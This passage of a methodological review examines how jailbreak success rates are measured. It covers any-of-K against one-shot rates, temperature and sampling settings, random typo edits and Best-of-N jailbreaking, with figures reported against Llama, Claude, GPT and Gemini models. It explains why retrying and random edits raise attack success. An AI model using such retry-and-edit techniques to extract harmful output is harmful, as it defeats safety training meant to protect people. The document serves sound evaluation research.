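To tell them apart, a tester needs many responses at each setting. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 100 prompts and the same 49 settings on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, but drew 49 responses per prompt at every setting, for a total of 240,100 responses per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original settings stopped at 1.0. They could then compute both the one-shot rate and the any-of-49 rate for each setting.

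For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, and also as top-p sampling or top-k sampling (which draws from the $k$ most probable tokens) allowed more candidate tokens. The researchers saw the same pattern on a second set of 160 prompts.

Sampling noise is unlikely to have hidden a change in the one-shot rate. Each rate is an average over 4,900 responses, so at a rate near 0.2, the standard deviation from sampling for this set of prompts is at most $\sqrt{0.16/4900}$, or about 0.6 percentage points.

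The replication also casts doubt on the ranking of the two methods. Unchanged prompts had a one-shot rate of about 20%, lower than the 31% reported for GCG on the same model. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it puts GCG ahead, whereas the earlier comparison of 89% against 31% put it behind. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 prompt versions, out of the 500 from its search, succeeded.

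### Why the average can stay still while the any-of-K rate rises

The researchers also estimated each prompt's probability of success at each setting. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to produce a harmful response, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly canceled in the average but not in the any-of-49 rate. A prompt whose success rate falls to 80% is still almost certain to succeed at least once in 49 tries, while a prompt that goes from 0% to 5% becomes likely to succeed at least once.

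Here are three invented sets of 100 prompts, all with a mean success probability of 0.2.

| Success probabilities | One try | Any of 10 | Any of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts at 1, 80 at 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 prompts at 0.8, 80 at 0.05 | 20% | 52% | 94% |
| All 100 prompts at 0.2 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The first set behaves like a model under greedy decoding, where repeating a prompt gains nothing. The second set resembles the shift that Chouldechova and colleagues observed. Prompts that always succeed in the first set succeed slightly less often in the second, and prompts that never succeed in the first now have a small chance. In the third set, nearly every prompt succeeds eventually.

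For one verdict on a randomly chosen prompt, the total variance is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ in all three sets, but it comes from different sources. In the first set, all of it comes from differences between prompts. In the second, 0.09 comes from differences between prompts and 0.07 from decoding. In the third, all of it comes from decoding. Raising the temperature in this way undoes the rounding that greedy decoding causes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the change as a rise in entropy, which here means that the prompts' probabilities spread over more of the range from 0 to 1. The variance between prompts can fall at the same time, as it does in the table.

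An average success rate is therefore not enough to calculate an any-of-K rate. Putting 0.2 into the formula gives the bottom row of the table, whichever set the prompts belong to. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, provides an example. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, one such attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would have succeeded practically every time. Some test cases must have been much harder than the average suggests, or the attempts must not have been independent.

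For large K, the average success rate over many prompts depends mostly on how many of them have a success probability close to zero. For any one prompt, the chance of no success falls exponentially with the number of tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the average can improve much more slowly, roughly as a power of K, because the easy prompts succeed early and a long tail of very hard ones remains.

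Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a formula. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests with no success after K tries is then approximately

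$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The mean success probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a small $\alpha$ means that many requests are bunched close to zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the mean is 0.2 and the any-of-50 rate is about 46%. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, the mean is still 0.2, but the any-of-50 rate is about 92%.

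The formula also helps when testers can't run all K tries. Estimating each request's $p$ from fewer tries and putting it into $1-(1-p)^K$ can underestimate success, because a request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero and is predicted never to succeed. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 tries for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Putting the estimates directly into the formula gave an average error of 12.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a method based on the beta distribution.

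### Resampling as a baseline

Unequal numbers of tries can also make a jailbreak look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which Chu, Liu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each jailbreak got about 50 tries per request, but the baseline was a single response to the original request. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, the reported baseline was 0.31 and the best jailbreak reached 0.88, with a margin of 0.04.

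Chouldechova and colleagues sent this model the same 160 unchanged requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Most of the other jailbreaks had reported success rates below 60%, so repeating the requests rivaled or beat methods that took far more effort to devise.

The 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect those judges to agree on most responses, but they didn't test this. A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and this model's one-shot rate rises with temperature, so some of the increase from 0.31 to 0.83 probably comes from the temperature rather than the extra tries.

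Many of the requests are also not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten about political activities and found that complying with only one would clearly break the policy the set was meant to reflect. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Requests like these raise the success rates of both jailbreaks and plain resampling.

A later experiment kept the wording, settings and judge fixed and varied the number of responses per request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. A judge model found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 it found at least one success for 50% of the requests. By the same judge, none of the eight jailbreaks they tested on this model succeeded on more than 30% of these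 requests, although each used at most 25 responses per request.

A 0% success rate in a single pass through the 50 requests is compatible with a 50% success rate within 100 tries per request. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success per try, about half of them would succeed within 100 tries, and a single pass through all 50 would have a 70% chance of producing no successes. The 50% figure depends on the judge. The rate was 100% under a rule that only looked for refusal phrases and about 42% in an informal manual review.

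Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the original request with the same settings and number of tries as the jailbreak, as well as with a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise say anyone who reports an any-of-K rate for a new jailbreak should show that it beats plain resampling. They also mention a stricter baseline, with a random edit to the prompt before each try.

With that baseline, a tester can separate the gain from retrying from the gain due to the new wording. If $A_K$ is the any-of-K rate, so that $A_1$ is the one-shot rate, then

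$$\underbrace{A_K(\text{edited})-A_1(\text{original})}_{\text{apparent gain}} = \underbrace{A_K(\text{original})-A_1(\text{original})}_{\text{retrying}} + \underbrace{A_K(\text{edited})-A_K(\text{original})}_{\text{wording}}$$

Suppose that a set of original requests succeeds 10% of the time in one try and 60% of the time in 50 tries, and that an edited version succeeds 70% of the time in 50 tries. A tester who measured only the 10% and the 70% would attribute the whole 60-point gain to the edit, although 50 of those points come from retrying.

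The wording term depends on K, so one matched comparison may not be enough. If an edit doubles a prompt's success probability from 5% to 10%, the any-of-50 rate rises only from 92% to 99.5%, because it was already near its ceiling. If the edit doubles the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the any-of-50 rate almost doubles, from 4.9% to 9.5%, but a test of ordinary size at K = 1 would probably miss the change. Reporting rates at several values of K avoids having to choose one in advance.

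### When users can retry

The any-of-K rate is still a useful measure. Feng and colleagues argue that at large K it measures risk more faithfully than the one-shot rate, because attackers can automate their requests and need only one success. Someone who runs an open model can also choose the decoding settings. The 89% reported by Huang and colleagues, which counts success in any of 392 responses across 49 settings, is a reasonable measure of what that person could achieve, but it isn't comparable with the success rate of a method that got one try.

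Testing with a single greedy response has the opposite problem, because a model can refuse every request under greedy decoding and still give harmful responses fairly often in actual use. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) calls single greedy responses the dominant practice in jailbreak research and criticizes the practice as unrealistic, since real chatbots usually sample.

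Low probabilities matter even when no single user keeps retrying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that many queries have a small chance, below 1%, of producing the behavior under study. A test with one response per query will usually miss this behavior, but it will occur in a service with millions of users.

If a thousand users each send one request from the sets in the table above, the expected number of harmful responses is 200, whichever set the requests come from. The one-shot rate is the right measure for this case. The any-of-50 rate measures what happens when a single user tries every request 50 times. That user gets a harmful response to 20 of the 100 requests in the first set and to practically all of them in the third.

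The right value of K depends on the user and the provider. Beyer and colleagues note that a provider could detect and filter many nearly identical requests, so 10,000 tries may be realistic on a private copy of a model but not on a monitored service. The choice of K can also affect which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th.

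An any-of-K rate can also combine the effects of sampling and wording. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, each try can use a newly generated version of the attack prompt as well as a new response. That suits their purpose of estimating total risk, but the rates don't show how much of the gain came from new wordings and how much from asking again.

### Which claims about settings survive

The decoding setting affects how much a user can gain by retrying. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high success rates come not from the settings alone, but from combining settings that produce varied output with a rule that counts an attack as successful if any of many responses succeeds. Under greedy decoding, 49 tries raise the chance of success little above that of a single try, while at a high temperature they can raise it a great deal. Because the two factors interact, the total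 gain can't be cleanly divided into a part due to the setting and a part due to the retries.

The broader claim that changing the settings makes a typical response more likely to be harmful holds for some models but not others. It fails for Llama 2 13B Chat over most of the range, but the 7B version showed a clearer rise in its one-shot rate as the temperature increased. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two reasoning models trained with its safety method. On one set of jailbreak prompts, their rates of harmful responses rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8, while top-p and top-k had milder effects. In contrast, the four models Larsen tested complied least often at the highest temperature.

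The choice of prompts can also make compliance appear to rise. Howard and colleagues found a 91.9% refusal rate at a temperature of 2, but they measured it only on prompts that the models refuse under greedy decoding, so the rate started at 100% and could only fall. To test whether temperature changes the average refusal rate, a tester must also include prompts that the models answer under greedy decoding, since the models may refuse some of those at a higher temperature.

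## Random character edits with decoding held greedy

A tester can measure the effect of wording by fixing the decoding setting and varying only the prompt. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random typos to harmful requests and used greedy decoding throughout. The same prompt should then always get the same response, so a changed verdict suggests that the edit caused it. They found that typos made compliance considerably more likely, but their main comparison gave each edited request 25 chances to succeed and each original request only one.

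### Twenty-five edits against one response

The requests came from a 450-prompt version of SORRY-Bench. For each type of edit, the researchers made 25 random versions of every request. Some types replaced, inserted or deleted individual characters. The number of changes was 5% of the prompt's length, so a 200-character prompt got ten changes. Other types inserted a single random string that was 5% as long as the prompt. The researchers used a judge model to check whether each response complied with the original request.

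A request counted as a success if the share of compliant responses among the 25 exceeded a threshold. Three of the researchers set the thresholds by labeling 1,220 cases of 25 responses each. In cases with replaced characters where none of the 25 responses truly complied, the judge labeled at least one as compliant 19.7% of the time. Requiring three responses labeled compliant instead of one cut this rate to 4.9% but missed 10.2% of the real successes. The best threshold required two such responses for inserted or deleted characters and one for unedited prompts.

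Five of the main models came from families with explicit safety training: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. The largest gain from any type of edit ranged from 11.6 to 21.6 percentage points across these models. Three models without explicit safety training gained about as much.

Under greedy decoding, 25 tries at the unedited prompt yield one distinct response, as Vega and colleagues point out, while the 25 edited prompts can yield 25. The comparison of one response against 392 has the same imbalance, except that here the extra variety comes from the edits.

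The imbalance can produce a gain of this size even if edits don't make compliance more likely on average. Suppose a model complies with 15 of 100 unedited requests. After a random edit, it complies 80% of the time with those 15 and 3.5% of the time with the other 85, which still averages 15%. If we try 25 edited versions of each request and count it as a success when at least two get compliant responses, all 15 succeed, and so do about 22% of the other 85. The success rate rises from 15% to about 33%.

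In one of the paper's side experiments, the researchers added random strings of 5 to 50 characters to the end of each request to Zephyr 7B, which has no explicit safety training. The model complied with an average of 81.5% to 83.3% of the edited prompts, depending on the length of the string, compared with 85.6% of the unedited ones. But 93.8% to 96.2% of requests got at least one compliant response in 25 tries. Since the average rate did not rise, the whole gain for this model came from having more tries.

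With greedy decoding, the models answered some edited versions of requests that they had refused in the original form. Sampling can't explain this, so wording does affect whether the models refuse. But we can't tell from the gains whether a typical typo makes a refusal less likely.

### The same edits with sampling

Vega and colleagues also ran the experiment at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, where repeated tries at the unedited prompt can give different responses too. The table shows the success rate for unedited prompts, followed in each case by the change from editing characters, averaged over the three types of edit.

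| Model | Greedy | Change | Temp. 0.7 | Change | Temp. 1.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | +13.6 | 23.6% | +5.6 | 26.0% | +4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | +12.1 | 38.7% | +2.5 | 44.9% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | +7.0 | 23.6% | −3.3 | 34.0% | −13.4 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | +20.2 | 33.3% | +5.8 | 40.0% | +3.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | +19.1 | 71.6% | −3.4 | 77.3% | −3.5 |
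| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | +20.4 | 89.3% | −1.3 | 91.6% | −1.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | +18.6 | 76.7% | −14.0 | 87.3% | −18.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | +10.7 | 97.1% | −1.3 | 98.0% | −1.6 |

The paper is inconsistent about what the unedited rates mean. Its table caption defines them as success in one try, but the formula in its methods section uses 25 tries. The 25-try reading is far more plausible. For Vicuna 7B, Xie and colleagues measured a rate of 37% with greedy decoding, close to the 41.3% in this paper, but only 32% for single responses at a temperature of 0.7. This paper's rate of 76.7% at that temperature makes sense only if the model had many tries.

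Vega and colleagues take the rise in the unedited rates as support for Huang and colleagues' claim that changing the temperature alone can be a successful attack. If the rates cover 25 tries, much of the rise probably comes from retrying, as it did in that earlier work.

When the comparison uses 25 varied responses both with and without the edits, most of the gains from editing shrink or turn into losses. The exceptions are in the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3 families, where at least one type of character edit still raises the success rate at both temperatures.

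If each try uses a new random edit and one sampled response, every try has the same chance $\bar p$ of success, where $\bar p$ is the request's chance of compliance averaged over all possible edits. The any-of-25 rate therefore depends only on $\bar p$ and not on how much the edits differ. A request for which half the edits have no chance of success and half have a 20% chance has the same any-of-25 rate as one for which every edit has a 10% chance. So edits help under sampling only if they raise the average chance of compliance, and this comparison doesn't measure how much wording variance there is. Best-of-N jailbreaking, another attack from 2024, also combines a new edit with a new sample on each try.

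The tuned thresholds put edited prompts at a disadvantage, because they require two or three compliant responses for an edited prompt but only one for an unedited prompt. The paper's appendix also reports results with a threshold of one for all prompts. Across eight models, three types of character edit and two temperatures, edited prompts did worse than unedited ones in 32 of 48 comparisons with the tuned thresholds, but in only 11 with the common threshold. The common threshold is biased in favor of edited prompts, because it counts many more of the judge's false alarms on them.

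A standard correction for judge errors can reconcile the two. If the judge raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of true failures and misses a share $m$ of true successes, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{1 - f - m}$$

For Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.7, requests with replaced characters succeeded 27.8% of the time with the tuned threshold and 41.8% with the common one. After correction, both rates are about 27%. The corrected rate for unedited requests is still 23.6%, so the edits raised the success rate by 3 to 4 points, compared with about 14 under greedy decoding. With either threshold, the edits raised the corrected rate for Phi 3 and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and Vicuna.

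The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model and decoding setting. That is doubtful for unedited prompts, because a greedy run produces one distinct response that the judge could mislabel, while a sampled run produces up to 25. If the judge made more false positives on the sampled responses, the unedited rates at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 are too high, and the edits did somewhat better than these figures show.

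All eight models complied with more unedited requests at both temperatures than under greedy decoding, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's closing claim that output sampling "only rarely decreases safety (and tends to improve it)". Sampling didn't make the edited prompts safer either. With deleted characters, success rates were higher at both temperatures for six models and changed by little more than a point for the other two. Editing raised success rates by less under sampling, mainly because the unedited prompts already succeeded more often.

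### What greedy decoding isolates

In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) argue that greedy decoding is essential for measuring a model's sensitivity to wording. They define paraphrase consistency as the share of responses that give the most common answer when several paraphrases of a prompt are each decoded greedily. Larsen's stability index is calculated the same way, but across seeds and temperatures instead of paraphrases. Flouro and Chadwick reason that greedy decoding removes all sampling noise, so any remaining disagreement must be "structural", meaning that it comes from the model's internal processing.

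The experiments tested one 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematical and factual questions and didn't cover refusals. The headline consistency of 23.8% also doesn't match the 29.6% and 44.0% reported for the two question sets. The definition and the argument are therefore more useful here than the numbers.

The argument is right that if decoding is truly deterministic and two paraphrases get different verdicts, the wording caused the difference. In practice, this still needs checking with repeated runs, because Larsen saw some verdicts change at temperature 0.

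Greedy decoding doesn't measure how large the effect of wording is, because it rounds each refusal probability to 0 or 1. Here are two invented requests, each with two equally common wordings. We again assume that the greedy response matches the majority verdict.

| Refusal probabilities of the two wordings | Wording variance with sampling | Wording variance with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |
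| 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.04 | 0 |

Ranking the two requests by paraphrase consistency would give the wrong order for anyone who deploys the model with sampling, because wording matters far more for the second request.

Consistency under greedy decoding across a whole benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many requests lie near the boundary between refusal and compliance. If two models responded equally strongly to typos, the one with more requests near that boundary would look less consistent.

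A result about single tokens makes the role of the boundary precise. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) studies speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. The mathematics applies equally to the token probabilities before and after an edit. Let $\gamma$ be the gap in probability between the most likely token and the runner-up. Let $\epsilon$ be an upper limit on how far the edit shifts the probabilities, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The top token stays the same whenever

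$$\gamma > \sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

An edit must cause a divergence of at least 0.4 to displace a top token that leads by 0.9, but a divergence of 0.0002 can be enough when the lead is 0.02. *MARS* (2026), on the same technique, notes that models often reach steps where the leading tokens are almost tied, which makes the greedy choice arbitrary. A long chain of thought has many such steps, so an edit could change whether a reasoning model refuses by flipping a near tie that has little to do with the request.

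Greedy decoding also hides changes in rare behavior. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) define the hidden tail mass of a prompt as the probability of a harmful response when the greedy response is harmless. If an edit raises this probability from 1% to 10%, a greedy test finds no effect because the model refuses both versions. Sampling each version 25 times would produce at least one harmful response 22% of the time for the original and 93% of the time for the edited one.

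The amount of harmful behavior that greedy decoding hides can also be small. Howard and colleagues took prompts that models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at a temperature of 2. Only 0.72% to 1.40% of the new responses were harmful, depending on the model.

### Typos and refusals on newer models

The more recent *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) compared one greedy response to each original prompt with one greedy response to each edited version, so neither version got more tries. It tested 50 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each request came in its original form, with light typing errors (about three character changes per message in the paper's wider tests), and with a typo in every second word. A judge model compared the responses to the original and edited versions.

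In 27 of the 294 pairs that the judge assessed (9.2%), the model refused in one case but not the other. Twelve of the changes were toward refusal and 15 toward compliance. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time, so the data provide no evidence that typos make these models more or less likely to refuse on average. With only 27 changes, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

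Most of the changes came from the heavy typos, which had rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen3, or about 22 changes in total. The paper presents these as rates of change toward compliance, but only 15 changes overall were in that direction, so the rates must include both directions. The remaining changes, about five, were among the 147 pairs with light typos, a rate of 3%. Some of these could be due to differences between identical greedy runs.

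David and colleagues also measured how typos affect the models' internal activations, and the results suggest why a few typos rarely change the verdict. At the mistyped token, the activation vector rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. In Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the activation at the final position by 4.7 degrees, while the typical angle between two unrelated prompts was 34.6 degrees. The final position matters because Howard and colleagues found that the activation there already indicates whether the model will refuse. David and colleagues used harmless prompts, so their measurements are only indirect evidence about refusals.

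Studies that sample one response per wording are harder to interpret because they mix the effects of wording and sampling. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sent 300 harmful requests, each in seven written forms, to five open models and collected one response per form from each model at its default decoding setting.

The direction of the changes can still indicate whether a new form had an effect. If it had none, the original and new responses would be two draws from the same distribution, and changes in each direction would be about equally common. In Maddula's data, 343 responses to the original requests were harmful. When the requests had emojis and a question frame added, 65 of those became harmless, while 26 harmless responses became harmful. The difference of 39 is about four times the standard deviation expected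 from chance, so the new form almost certainly had an effect overall. We can't tell how many of the other changes came from sampling.

The overall figure also combines opposite effects. The added emojis raised the rate of harmful responses from 91.0% to 98.7% for Mistral 7B but lowered it for both Gemma models.

Some edits reduce harmful responses because the model no longer understands the request. Maddula's judge labeled these responses separately, as misunderstandings. When digits replaced some of the letters and emojis followed the text, only 26 of the 343 harmful responses stayed harmful. Another 67 became safe, but 242 became misunderstandings, such as an answer to a different question. A human annotator used the misunderstanding label less often than the judge on prompts like these, so 242 may be too high. A judge with only "refuse" and "comply" labels would have to give these responses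 one of the two, and a tester could then mistake a failure to understand the prompt for a change in the model's willingness to help.

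## The unedited-prompt baseline in the Best-of-N experiments

To test an edit fairly, a tester has to give the unedited prompt the same number of tries at the same decoding setting. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran this control on commercial models in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack randomly edits a harmful request, samples one response, and repeats with new edits until a response is harmful or the tries run out. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but the control still helps separate the effect of editing from the effect of retrying.

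### Five hundred tries with edits and without

The test set was 159 requests from HarmBench. On each try, the edits scrambled letters inside words, randomly changed capitalization and altered a few characters. A GPT-4o grader flagged responses it judged harmful, and the researchers checked those by hand. As a control, they sent each request unedited 500 times at temperature 1 and 500 times at temperature 0.

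The paper reports the success rate within 500 edited tries at temperature 1 and how many times higher this was than the baseline rate. Dividing the first number by the second gives the baseline rate.

| Model, as named in the text | Edited | Times baseline | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 3.5 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 22 | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 3.5 | 19% |

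The last two names are probably swapped. The paper's cost table gives success rates of 66.0% for GPT-4o and 56.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 500 tries, so the 22-fold gain and the 2.5% baseline probably belong to Claude. When each request was sent to Claude once without edits, only 0.6% succeeded.

The success rates for edited requests are probably also somewhat too high. The main runs allowed up to 10,000 tries but stopped at each request's first success. To estimate the success rate within 500 tries, the researchers repeatedly shuffled each request's results, which tends to move the single success from the end of a run to an earlier position. A request that needs 1,000 tries on average has a 39% chance of success within 500 tries, but shuffled runs would put it at about 67%. If the requests' difficulties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as the paper's data roughly suggest, the shuffling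 adds 8 to 10 percentage points to the three rates in the table. The unedited runs had only 500 tries in total, so their rates at 500 tries don't have this problem. Edited requests still have higher success rates than unedited ones on all three models after 10 points are subtracted.

At temperature 0, repeating the unedited request gained almost nothing, as expected, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### The gain comes from a higher average

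Hughes and colleagues suggest that edits work by adding variance to the model's input, which makes its output more varied. Their baseline comparison can't show this, because every try uses a new edit, as in the typo experiments with sampling. A request's any-of-K rate is therefore $1-(1-m)^K$, where $m$ is its chance of compliance averaged over all possible edits.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* supports this formula. It reanalyzed the Best-of-N data one request at a time and found the exponential pattern that a constant chance of success on each try would produce.

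Edits therefore beat resampling whenever $m$ is greater than $p_0$, the unedited prompt's chance of compliance. Edits that added wording variance without raising the average would bring no gain.

When edits raise the average $m$, they also raise the variance of a single verdict, which equals $m(1-m)$ and grows as $m$ moves up from zero. The higher variance is a result of the higher average, so it doesn't explain why the average rose.

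A large gain over 500 tries can come from a small absolute change in that average. If all requests were equally hard, a rise from 2.5% to 56% would mean a 32-fold increase in the chance per try, from about 0.005% to 0.16%. The model would still refuse the edited request more than 99.8% of the time. Requests do differ in difficulty, so these numbers only give a sense of scale.

### Forecasts that need only the average

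Several methods for predicting risk over many tries also depend only on each request's average chance of success. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the success rate within 10,000 tries. For text prompts, the predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

The beta-distribution method of Feng and colleagues likewise describes how this average varies between requests. For random text edits on GPT-4.1-mini, the method used 100 tries per request to predict a success rate of 89.4% within 1,000 tries, and the measured rate was 92.6%. A forecast like this can be accurate regardless of how much of the variability comes from wording and how much from sampling.

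*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In its model of Best-of-N attacks, the exponent slowly increases with the number of tries, because very hard requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies. Biroli fitted this model and the beta distribution to runs with up to 100 edits per request, then extrapolated both to 10,000. For two small Qwen models, the new model's forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution. This disagreement is about how requests differ from each other, so settling it wouldn't show how much of the refusal variability for any one request comes from changes to its wording.

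*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* applies similar reasoning to a service that receives a new query each time. It uses samples of 100 or 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one bad output over up to 500,000 queries.

### Edits at temperature 0

A second control gives some information about how much the edits differ. Hughes and colleagues reran the attack at temperature 0 with the edits still in place, this time with 10,000 tries per request. The success rate was only 0.7 points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus, but 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the drops were small, which they attribute to the edits supplying enough variety even without random sampling.

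Success rates after 10,000 tries are a poor guide to how much the chance per try changed, because many requests have already succeeded by then. A better measure is the number of tries at temperature 1 that would give the same success rate. For Claude 3 Opus, a loss of 0.7 points is equivalent to making about 7,800 tries instead of 10,000. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, a loss of 27.7 points is equivalent to making about 400, or perhaps 1,100 after allowing for the shuffling. If the chance of compliance changed by the same factor for every request, the average chance fell by about a fifth for Opus and by roughly a factor of ten or more for Gemini.

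Suppose the greedy response always matches the majority verdict. If every edited version of a request had the same 1% chance of compliance, the model would refuse them all under greedy decoding, so success at temperature 0 requires some edits that raise the chance above 50%. For Opus, such edits seem to be nearly as common as successes are at temperature 1, which suggests that the chance of compliance varies widely between edits. For Gemini 1.5 Pro they are much rarer, so more of its successes at temperature 1 must come from edits that the model usually refuses.

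This inference is only as reliable as the majority assumption, and the temperature-0 runs weren't perfectly deterministic. The researchers think the remaining randomness contributed little compared with the edits.

### Resampling the prompts that succeeded

The strongest evidence on wording variance comes from a check that Hughes and colleagues ran to see whether the edited prompts that had produced a harmful response would do so reliably. They sent each of these prompts another 100 times.

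| Model | Harmful again, temp. 1 | Harmful again, temp. 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The figures for individual models are safer to use than the paper's averages, which are inconsistent. For temperature 1, the paper gives the average as 30%, 32% and about 20% in different places, while the six figures in the table average 28.6%. For temperature 0, it gives 47%, but the table's figures average 32.8%.

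The paper concludes that the attack exploits randomness in the system and doesn't find reliably harmful prompts, and most of these prompts do fail more often than they succeed. But their wording must also have made a difference, because they succeed again at rates of 15% to 46%. If randomness were the whole explanation, a prompt that had succeeded once would succeed again with probability $m$, the same as any other edited version of the request, and $m$ is probably below 1% for a request that took hundreds of tries.

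A short calculation, which the paper doesn't make, turns these rates into a wording share. Let $p$ be the chance of compliance for one particular edited version. The attack finds each version with a probability proportional to its $p$, so the versions it finds are, on average, more likely than others to succeed. Their average chance of succeeding again is

$$r = \frac{\text{E}[p^2]}{\text{E}[p]} = \frac{\text{E}[p^2]}{m}$$

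The wording variance is $\text{E}[p^2]-m^2$, which equals $m(r-m)$. The total variance of one verdict is $m(1-m)$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\text{wording share} = \frac{r-m}{1-m}$$

With $m = 0.01$ and $r = 0.30$, the wording share is 29%, and sampling accounts for the other 71%.

Here are three invented requests that all have an average compliance of 1%. If every try uses a new edit, they all have the same success rate within 100 tries, but they differ in how often a successful prompt succeeds again.

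| How edited versions behave | 100 edits, one try each | 10 edits, ten tries each | Succeeds again ($r$) | Wording share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comply 1% of the time | 63% | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 in 30 complies 30% of the time, the rest never | 63% | 28% | 30% | 29% |
| 1 in 100 always complies, the rest never | 63% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The third column shows that a wider spread lowers the success rate when several tries share an edit, because all ten tries fail if the model never complies with that version. Biroli derives the general rule that, for the same total number of tries, sampling repeated responses to fewer edits never gives a higher success rate than using a new edit each time, and that the gap grows with the variance between edits.

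The re-success rate is an upper limit on the wording share, because $(r-m)/(1-m)$ is never greater than $r$. The two are almost equal for hard requests, where $m$ is close to zero, but can differ widely for easy ones. If $m$ is 20% and $r$ is 30%, the wording share is only 12.5%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than half of the requests that eventually succeeded needed over 50 tries, so $m$ was probably no more than a few percent for most of them. A rough estimate of the wording share at temperature 1 is therefore up to about 46% for Claude and 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

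The calculation holds for one request at a time and assumes that the edits are independent draws from one distribution. Each request contributes only one successful prompt, so only the average over many requests is informative. That average leaves out every request that never succeeded, which is about half of the set for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 5% for GPT-4o-mini.

The estimate of $r$ also assumes an accurate judge. If some of the original successes were random false positives, those prompts would rarely succeed again and $r$ would come out too low. If the judge consistently misclassified the responses to certain prompts, $r$ would come out too high.

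These shares apply to heavy edits. Each letter had a 60% chance of being randomly recapitalized, and each word of more than three letters had the same chance of being scrambled. The wording share could be much smaller for light typos.

At temperature 0, most of the prompts either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time. Greedy decoding rounds success rates towards 0 or 100% in this way, which explains how the average could change so little while the individual rates moved. The prompts probably came from the main runs, where the attack would have selected them at temperature 1. If so, the temperature-0 column doesn't show how much of the variability comes from wording.

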